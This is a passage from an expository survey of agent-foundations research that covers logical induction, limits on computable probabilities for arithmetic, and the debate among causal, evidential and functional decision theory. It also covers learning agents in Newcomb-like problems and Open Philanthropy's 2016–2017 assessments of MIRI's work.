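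The function's description of itself is not quite exact. For example, $P$ gives probability 1 to the sentence "this sentence has probability less than 1". It also gives probability 1 to the claims that the sentence's probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, and to the claim that it is below 1. The actual probability is 1, so the error is smaller than any positive number. The proof shows that such a function exists but doesn't give a program to compute it.

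### Beliefs as prices

In 2016 Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all at MIRI, found a single criterion that achieves many of these aims and that a program can satisfy. It is a weaker version of the Dutch book standard, which only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet. It requires only that no *efficient* betting strategy can make unlimited profit at bounded risk.

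Their setup has three parts:

- A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences. For example, the list $D_n$ for day $n$ might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most $n$ characters.
- The reasoner publishes a *price* $P_n(A)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $A$ on each day $n$. It has to buy and sell shares in $A$ at this price. A share is worth a dollar if $A$ is true and nothing if $A$ is false, so the price acts as a probability.
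- A *trader* decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it takes to work out its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$.

The number of shares a trader buys also has to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could exploit the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". It would buy below 50 cents, where the sentence is true, and sell at 50 cents or above, where it is false, so it would profit at every price. A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither.

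It remains to define what it means for a trader to win, given that the truth of many sentences is still unknown. Call an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence a *plausible world* on day $n$ if it follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in $D_n$ true. In each plausible world $W$, the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value. Let $T_i$ be the trades made on day $i$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

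$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\textstyle\sum_{i \le n} T_i\right) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is a fixed sum that the trader never risks losing more than, and no limit to what it might gain.

This definition also counts profits on sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "$A$ or $B$" but proves neither $A$ nor $B$. A trader buys ten shares of $A$ at 20 cents and ten of $B$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once "$A$ or $B$" is on the list, these shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

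A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

### Two traders at work

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this as a general rule, only separately for each input by running the program. Let $A_n$ be the statement "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", and suppose the market always prices an unproved $A_n$ at 0.4. A trader buys one share for 40 cents, waits until the deductive process proves the statement, and then buys a share in the next unproved one. The trader makes 60 cents each time. After 100 rounds it is 60 dollars ahead, and it never has more than 40 cents at risk. It therefore exploits the market, so these prices can't belong to a logical inductor.

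Waiting is essential. Suppose the deductive process proves $A_n$ on day $10n$, and an impatient trader buys a share in $A_n$ every day. After 1,000 days, it has made 60 dollars from the first 100 statements. It also holds 900 shares in unproved statements, which cost 360 dollars and are worthless in some plausible worlds. Its possible losses grow forever, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market, even though every share will eventually pay out. (The patient trader also needs a small adjustment to make its purchases continuous.)

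The second example has no pattern to find. Take a sequence of digits of $\pi$ so far out that no efficient method can predict them, and let the $n$th statement say that the $n$th of these digits is a 7. Suppose a tenth of the digits are 7s but the market prices every statement at 0.15. A trader that starts with a dollar sells a number of shares equal to a tenth of its current wealth, and waits for the digit before betting again. If the digit isn't a 7, its wealth grows by 1.5%. If it is, its wealth falls by 8.5%. In 150 bets with 15 sevens, its wealth is multiplied by

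$$1.015^{135} \times 0.915^{15} \approx 1.97$$

The trader therefore roughly doubles its money every 150 bets and can never lose more than its first dollar. If the price were too low, a similar trader could profit by buying. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore approach 0.1. Each price stays near 0.1 until there is time to compute the digit, then goes to 0 or 1. The theorem behind this result assumes that no efficient trader can pick out a subsequence of the digits in which 7s are more or less common, even by using the market's own prices.

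### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. List all the efficient traders, and take one more of them into account each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget in some plausible world. Include copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will need.
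3. Combine all of these into one "supertrader", with weights that shrink fast enough to keep its total possible loss finite. If any trader on the list can exploit the market, so can the supertrader.
4. Each day, find prices at which the supertrader makes almost no profit in any world.

Step 4 is easiest to see with one sentence. If the supertrader would buy shares at a price of 1, then a price of 1 works, because buyers can't gain at that price. If it would sell at 0, then a price of 0 works, because sellers can't gain. Otherwise its demand changes from buying to selling as the price rises from 0 to 1, and because demand is continuous, it is zero at some price along the way. With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

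A program can find these prices only approximately, so the algorithm allows the supertrader a profit of up to $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The supertrader's total profit therefore never exceeds 1 dollar, so it can't exploit the market, which means no efficient trader can either.

### What a logical inductor learns

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could make money from the failure. For example, each price must converge, because if the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense.

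Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve for provable statements, since a program can give every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and then switch to 1. A logical inductor does much better because it also learns to trust theorems before they are proved. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, then the probability that the inductor assigns to $A_n$ on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however long the proofs take to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

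A logical inductor also learns relationships between statements. In the example of the slow program, the probabilities it assigns to "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" will add up to about 1 long before anyone can run the program.

Logical inductors are also *calibrated*. Suppose every statement in an efficiently generated sequence can be proved or disproved, and a logical inductor gives some of them probabilities near 80%. If the fraction of those that are true converges, its limit is near 80%.

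The condition that the fraction settles down is necessary. For example, suppose statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the statements in a cluster are true if that cluster's own unpredictable digit of $\pi$ is even, and false if it is odd. A price of 50% is sensible for each statement. But each cluster, once complete, makes up about 90% of the statements so far, so the fraction of true statements keeps swinging between about 90% or more and 10% or less. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the prices will look calibrated infinitely often.

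If PA can neither prove nor disprove a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The price can't fall to 0, because a trader could then buy one share when it dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would risk at most a dollar, but its possible winnings would have no limit, since there is always a plausible world in which every share pays out.

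If Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, it can neither prove nor disprove the sentence "PA is consistent", and a logical inductor never becomes certain of it. But the inductor learns from experience to give high probability to versions of the claim that limit the length of the proof. For any computable function $f$, the probability it gives on day $n$ to "no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols leads to a contradiction in PA" approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

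A logical inductor's limiting prices can also be used to predict observations. If symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$, which the theory's axioms don't constrain, are added to the language to stand for observed bits, the limiting prices give every sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it.

The theorems on self-reference bear most directly on the problem of trusting a successor. A logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices. For the paradoxical sentence about being priced below 50 cents, its price approaches 50 cents. It also trusts its future self, in roughly this sense:

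$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

If it learns that it will later give $A$ a probability above 0.9, it gives $A$ at least about 0.9 now.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain why this formula isn't quite right. Let $A$ be the sentence "my later price for this sentence is below 0.9". Anyone told that the later price is above 0.9 knows that $A$ is false and should give it a probability near 0. The actual theorem therefore uses a blurred threshold, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a small range of prices above $p$.

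Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for agents that rely only on proof. But the inductor's self-trust extends only to its own later prices, not to a successor with a different design. Like most of the theorems here, the guarantee describes only what happens eventually.

### Guarantees without deadlines

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a method of handling logical uncertainty, and logical inductors have the first 12. The algorithm was designed only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties follow. This is good evidence that the logical induction criterion captures something important about reasoning under logical uncertainty, much as the Dutch book argument supports the probability axioms.

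"Logical Induction" nonetheless calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm finds each day's prices by brute-force search and considers how every combination of truth values would affect its traders. For 100 independent sentences, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations. Admitting only faster traders would reduce the computation, but the algorithm would miss more patterns.

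The guarantees also don't cover any particular day. One of the theorems shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its prices on day 23 to 0. It also remains one if you replace its prices for the first billion days with nonsense. So we can't tell from the criterion alone whether to rely on an estimate that a system gives today.

In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues argue that theory of this kind could still help people to build reliable systems. Practical programs will use heuristics, and designers will find it easier to make them robust if they can relate them to an algorithm that is known to behave well in principle. Bayes' rule served this purpose for MYCIN's critics, but it gave them an exact answer for each case. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine the right price of any unproved sentence on any day, so it is a much less useful standard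 for checking a heuristic. (Later work on heuristic estimates for neural networks aims at more practical methods.)

A logical inductor also works through sentences on a schedule that doesn't depend on which ones an agent needs. An agent deciding whether to open a gate needs a good probability for "opening it is safe" soon, but the inductor may not produce one in time. It is also unclear whether the inductor gives sensible probabilities for what would follow from a false statement, such as "this program outputs 'right'" when the program actually outputs "left".

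### What no program can compute

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, worked out how far any method of this kind can go. They start from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of scientific reasoning. Its language should be able to express scientific hypotheses, so it must include at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible to their users, and ideally computable.

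In 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir used probabilities that give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so that all the uncertainty would be about empirical matters. The first result of Mercier and colleagues is that these probabilities are not *arithmetically definable*, which means that no formula of arithmetic defines their values. If one did, "the probability of $A$ is 1" would define arithmetical truth in the language of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

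Gaifman and Snir knew about this, and called a probability function definable if a formula could define its values on simple sentences about observations. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition leaves out the arithmetic, which was the reason for using a rich language.

A natural response is to require only that the probabilities respect what PA can *prove*. This doesn't help as long as the Gaifman condition stays, because the two requirements together force the probabilities to match the truth:

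1. Take a sentence of the form "some number has $\psi$", where a computer can check $\psi$ for each number. If it is true, PA can prove it by pointing to an example, so it has probability 1.
2. If it is false, PA can refute $\psi$ for each number separately. Every finite list of cases then has probability 0, and so, by the Gaifman condition, does the whole sentence.
3. Negating a sentence turns a probability of 1 into 0 and vice versa. The Gaifman condition then extends the result to sentences with one more layer of "some" or "every", and so on through all of arithmetic.

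So the Gaifman condition must be dropped too. Mercier and colleagues show that some probability assignments that respect provability in PA are computable in the limit. Their construction goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one that is consistent with PA and the earlier choices, and otherwise accepting its negation. Accepted sentences have probability 1 and all others have probability 0. A program can approach this result by assuming each sentence is consistent until it finds a contradiction, then going back and changing its choices. Evidence can't change probabilities of 0 or 1, but it can change the intermediate probabilities produced by a weighted average of several such assignments.

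They also prove that no program can compute such probabilities outright, to any accuracy one asks for. Suppose one could.

1. Go through the sentences in order. For each sentence, choose either it or its negation, so that the probability of all the choices so far being true together stays above 0.
2. At least one option always works, because the probabilities of the two options add up to that of the earlier choices. A program can find it by computing both to greater and greater accuracy until one is clearly above 0.
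3. The choices never contradict PA or each other, because PA would refute any contradictory combination, which would then have probability 0.
4. The program would therefore have settled every sentence of arithmetic consistently with PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out.

The same is true of programs whose guesses only rise towards the right value, or only fall. We could at least have learned from such guesses that a probability is above or below some number. We can learn neither from guesses that can move either way, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that probabilities computable only in the limit are useless in practice. They compare these probabilities with statisticians' large-sample methods, which are also exact only in the limit. Scientists can trust those methods because they know something about how quickly the errors shrink.

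Mercier and colleagues ask for a middle ground, a computable probability function that in some sense learns logic. A logical inductor is such a function. Its prices on each day are computable, so by Mercier and colleagues' theorem they can't be fully coherent on any day. The daily prices converge to limiting prices that are coherent and therefore not computable. The limiting prices must also violate the Gaifman condition, as the consistency of PA illustrates. For every $n$, the statement "no proof in PA of up to $n$ symbols leads to a contradiction" has a limiting price of 1, but the statement "no proof in PA of any length leads to a contradiction" has a limiting price below 1.

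The theorem also explains why logical inductors have no general deadlines. No program can compute, for every sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit. If one could, we could compute the limiting prices by running the inductor until that day, but those prices are uncomputable. A faster algorithm or a bigger computer wouldn't change this. Useful deadlines are still possible for narrower classes of sentences, such as statements about programs with a known limit on their running time.

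## Choosing when others predict or copy the agent (functional decision theory, 2017)

The expected-utility formula contains the term $P_A(o)$, the probability of outcome $o$ *if* one performs act $A$. Decision theorists disagree about what "if" means here. The disagreement doesn't matter for the walker with the umbrella, whose decision neither affects the weather nor reveals anything about it, but it matters a lot when somebody can predict the agent's choice or another copy of the agent faces the same choice. Software is often in this position, because people can read its code and run it more than once.

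### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example, *Newcomb's problem*, in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, an opaque one and a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already examined the agent. She put a million dollars in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

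*Evidential decision theory* treats the act as evidence about the state of the world, and uses ordinary conditional probability:

$$EU_{\text{evid}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(a, s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state, "full" or "empty". Taking one box has an expected value of $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$ dollars. Taking both has an expected value of $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$ dollars. So an agent that follows the theory takes one box.

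*Causal decision theory* counts only what the act brings about:

$$EU_{\text{caus}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid do(a))\, U(a, s)$$

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams. To compute $do(a)$, one sets the act to $a$, ignores whatever normally influences the act, and recalculates only what the act influences. The act can't influence a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. If that box is full with probability $p$, taking only that box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever $p$ is, so it *dominates* taking one.

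The predictor can follow this argument too, so causal decision theorists usually find the opaque box empty. They reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that taking an extra 1,000 dollars is not a mistake when the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The players sit in separate rooms and cannot affect each other's moves, so two copies that follow causal decision theory both defect and get $1,000 each. Two copies that follow evidential decision theory both cooperate, because each player's cooperation is near-certain evidence of the other's.

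Evidential decision theory has trouble elsewhere, because it also counts correlations that are no use to the agent. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give an example with a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost a million dollars. A blackmailer knows whether the rumour is true and can predict what the homeowner will do. He sends a letter demanding 1,000 dollars only if exactly one of these is true:

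- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay;
- there are termites, and the homeowner won't pay.

Once the letter arrives, paying is strong evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But people who pay have termites just as often as people who refuse. Those who pay just get the letter on different occasions from those who refuse, and lose 1,000 dollars each time.

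Causal decision theory gives an equally odd answer in a case due to Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. He predicts people perfectly but can't predict a truly random coin, which you can buy for a dollar and use to choose a city. You value your life at 1,000 dollars. Buying the coin raises your chance of survival from zero to one half. Under causal decision theory, you still shouldn't buy it. Death's location is already fixed, so the probabilities of surviving in the two cities add up to 1, and the better city must be worth at least 500 dollars, while the coin is worth only 499 after you subtract its price.

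### The five-and-ten problem

Both formulas assume we can say what would happen under each act, including acts that a deterministic program will never perform. If the program can prove it will go left, then $P(\text{right}) = 0$, and the probability of anything given "right" is $0/0$. The program needs a *logical counterfactual*, an account of what would follow if it went right. Formal logic doesn't supply a useful one, because it counts "if $A$ then $B$" as true whenever $A$ is false.

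Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can fail with a program that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The program searches for a proof that if it takes the five, it gets $x$ dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets $y$ dollars. If it finds such a proof with $x$ larger than $y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement to be proved when $x = 5$ and $y = 0$.

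1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$. Given enough time, the program finds a proof that favours the five, and takes the five.
2. It then gets 5 dollars, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half has a false condition and is true as well.
4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The program's theory can prove this, because the argument uses only the code of the program and its environment.
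5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves $P$. The program finds the proof and takes the five.

The same kind of loop makes two FairBots cooperate, but here it produces the worse result. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the program more likely to find the proof.

Several obvious repairs don't solve the problem. A program that tries short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds will take the ten in this simple case, but if the environment is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be the shorter one. Adding a little uncertainty removes the division by zero but doesn't make the answers sensible. For example, a program might reason that it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and avoid that path because damaged programs do badly.

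Forcing the program to try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, gives it real experience to learn from. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a habitual one. Suppose the program applies for work as a security guard, and the employer can read its code. The employer would never hire a program that steals as a matter of policy, but might not punish a rare random theft.

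Causal decision theory gets the five-and-ten problem right if someone supplies a diagram with an arrow from the act to the money. Setting the act to "ten" then gives ten dollars. But drawing the diagram requires separating the program from the rest of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the difficulty. A human designer can do this from outside, but nobody has a general method for a program to do it itself.

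### Choosing a policy, or the output of an algorithm

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. The agent chooses a policy, which specifies an act for each possible observation. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility as calculated before any observation, and follows it even if a different act looks better later.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But Bob knows how she thinks, so if she would show a low card, he infers that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory,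 she therefore hides even a low card.

This works if the agent can foresee every situation it might face. A real agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self may not have known enough to choose a good policy.

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, is closely related. It keeps the form of causal decision theory but changes what the agent imagines altering:

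$$EU_{\text{func}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid do(\text{my algorithm outputs } a))\, U(a, s)$$

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, if a predictor has an accurate model of the agent, the prediction and the act both depend on what the agent's algorithm outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*. Imagining a different output therefore means imagining a different prediction, and in Newcomb's problem this gives the same values as the evidential calculation, 990,000 and 11,000 dollars. Copies of an agent cooperate with each other for the same reason. But whether there are termites doesn't depend on the algorithm's output, so an agent following the theory doesn't pay the blackmailer.

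Functional decision theory also differs from both older theories in a case based on one by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift into town in return for 1,000 dollars on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller means to pay. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, and paying isn't evidence of anything good, so a traveller who follows causal or evidential decision theory won't pay. The driver can usually tell this in advance and leaves the traveller behind. A traveller who follows functional decision theory pays, because if dying is as bad as losing a million dollars, the policy of paying has an expected cost of about 11,000 dollars, compared with about 990,000 for refusing.

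The formula requires a diagram that shows what would change if the algorithm's output changed. Pearl explained how to work out causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also concedes that the theory needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to count. So functional decision theory gives definite answers in textbook cases, where a human has drawn the diagram, but a program can't yet follow it in an unfamiliar situation.

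### Objections and replies

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he recommended major revisions when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. One reason was that the paper lacked an account of logical counterfactuals. If the algorithm in fact outputs "one box", then "it outputs 'two boxes'" is a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows, including that the opaque box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. That comparison is less reassuring for the five-and-ten problem, which arises when the program can prove what it will do, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false.

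MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a machine is running. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" there and the same function if it means "positive", yet the foreign calculator is physically identical in both cases. MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory's recommendations depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

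MacAskill's best-known objection to functional decision theory is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb on the left because she predicted that you would take the right. You can see the bomb, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because if your algorithm output "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, you should choose the better outcome when you know for certain what each act will lead to.

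Abram Demski defended the recommendation in a reply to MacAskill. Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking the left box saves 100 dollars and carries a $10^{-24}$ risk of burning to death, so it is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. Demski compares objecting once the bomb is visible to calling a good bet irrational because it lost. This standard is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a choice should depend on the situation the agent is in. The dispute is about whether a theory should evaluate acts or policies, and another example is unlikely to settle it.

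The claim that functional decision theorists "get more utility" also depends on what we count. Schwarz notes that once the blackmailer's demand has arrived, or the agent can see the million, an agent following causal decision theory does better. Functional decision theorists do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Even then, they sometimes do worse. Suppose you know that having children would make you miserable, but your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "no children", you would probably not exist. The theory therefore recommends having children, which makes you miserable.

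Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to make such comparisons precise. He measures a decision theory by how well a whole population would do if somebody imposed the theory on it, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is one he proposes, in which agents maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

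### The case for causal decision theory

Many decision theorists think that causal decision theory is correct. In the most detailed recent defence, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) blames the long stalemate on vague examples and asks how the predictor could work.

An ordinary predictor would use statistical patterns in people's backgrounds and histories. She wouldn't have to be very accurate, because with these amounts of money, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever her accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal argues that taking both boxes is clearly right once we picture such a predictor in detail.

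Functional decision theory often agrees with causal decision theory. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only at eye colour, *Cheating Death in Damascus* recommends taking both boxes, because eye colour doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm. People who take one box will still be richer on average in that experiment. Supporters of functional decision theory argue against causal decision theory on the grounds that one-boxers end up rich, so the same argument counts against their own theory here.

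Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would be possible only if the predictor simulated the participant's thoughts. Participants then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. A simulated participant who chooses one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million, so causal decision theory recommends one box. Neal regards this scenario as far-fetched for human beings, but it is ordinary for a program, since anyone with the code can run it. The argument doesn't extend to the prisoner's dilemma, where Neal still recommends defecting.

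Causal decision theorists can also treat how to act and what kind of agent to build as separate questions. MacAskill suggests applying causal decision theory to both, so defecting may be the right act even though cooperativeness is the right disposition if others can detect it. Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about others, or is too proud to pay blackmailers. Schwarz's approach works in many everyday cases, but it changes what the agent wants, which is a drawback if its designers already have a particular goal in mind.

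Yudkowsky and Soares see the gap between acts and dispositions as a flaw. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week should rewrite itself now to take one box, because the rewrite will cause a more favorable prediction. It would make no such change for predictions already made. Some causal decision theorists accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time like this. An AI system that began with causal decision theory and could modify itself would probably not follow it for long. For the same reason, causal and functional decision theorists would often advise a designer to build much the same system, at least when the predictions have not yet been made.

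### What learning algorithms settle on

Most AI systems learn from rewards rather than calculating expected utilities from a diagram, and their training may lead them to behave like a decision theory that nobody chose. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied this in settings where rewards depend on the agent's *policy* as well as its acts. One of their examples is a self-driving car. On a single day, careful driving may be safer and take little extra time. But if other drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and the benefits shrink.

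In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability $q$, and the predictor knows $q$ but not the individual choice. She fills the opaque box with probability $q$. It is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5. The average rewards are then:

- $10q$ for taking one box;
- $10q + 5$ for taking both;
- $q \times 10q + (1-q)(10q+5) = 5 + 5q$ for the policy as a whole.

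The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But a *value-based* learner estimates the average reward of each act and shifts towards the act with the highest estimate. It finds that taking both boxes is always worth 5 more than taking one, so if it converges, it takes both every time and earns 5.

Bell and colleagues proved more generally that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it uses is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. A learner that stops exploring too early could still get stuck taking only one box.

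In a version of the Damascus problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner, which picks the apparently best act except for rare experiments, can't do this, so it keeps switching between cities and never converges. Learners that randomize more smoothly do converge in many such problems, but Bell and colleagues constructed one where they don't.

These results depend on what the predictor can see and on how the learner is designed. If the predictor instead forecasts each act with fixed accuracy, the task becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and a value-based learner will discover that taking one box pays better. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that learners which assign values directly to whole policies converge to the best policy by the evidential standard. Choosing a learning algorithm, even for unrelated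 reasons, may therefore also determine which decision theory the system follows.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI-like agents that also predict their own actions, and finds that they reason as evidential decision theory recommends, so they might also pay the termite blackmailer. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses small Newcomb-like problems to test a learner that plans for the worst case over a set of possibilities. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses language models' answers to Newcomb-like questions as one measure of how similar two models are, since similarity gives copies a reason to cooperate.

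## The dispute over whether the theory would help (2016–2022)

From 2016 onwards, some of the most careful critics of MIRI's research agreed with MIRI that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory descriptions of how an AI system should reason and choose. But they doubted that better descriptions would make real systems much safer, and some thought other research would help more.

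### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was considering a large grant to MIRI but found its research hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent them to expert reviewers. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about software that reasons about programs like itself. The reviewers were four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

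Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

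One adviser wanted to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not", and cared less about what a reasoner does in the limit. The adviser gave research on Q-learning as an example of better work. Q-learning is a common reinforcement learning method that tends to overestimate how good actions are because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is then +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. *Double Q-learning* picks the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, which removes the bias in this example. Applying this method to deep reinforcement learning improved performance.

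In a reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that such work was valuable but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. Soares also didn't dispute that people would, by default, build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reason. The disagreement was probably that Soares was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a system that nobody understood in this way, and more optimistic about using basic research to change which kind of system came first.

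The review is good evidence of how MIRI's papers looked to outside experts in 2016, but weaker evidence about whether the theory would help. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, later pointed out that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

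The following year, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), one of the main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

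### Dewey's assessment

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda for the review. In 2017 he published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design. He had often found it difficult to get clear reasons for the research from MIRI's staff, so he began by reconstructing the best case he could:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
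2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers should therefore start by finding such a description.

Dewey agreed with the first step, and agreed that *some* plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's research would supply one. He thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance when he took other research into account.

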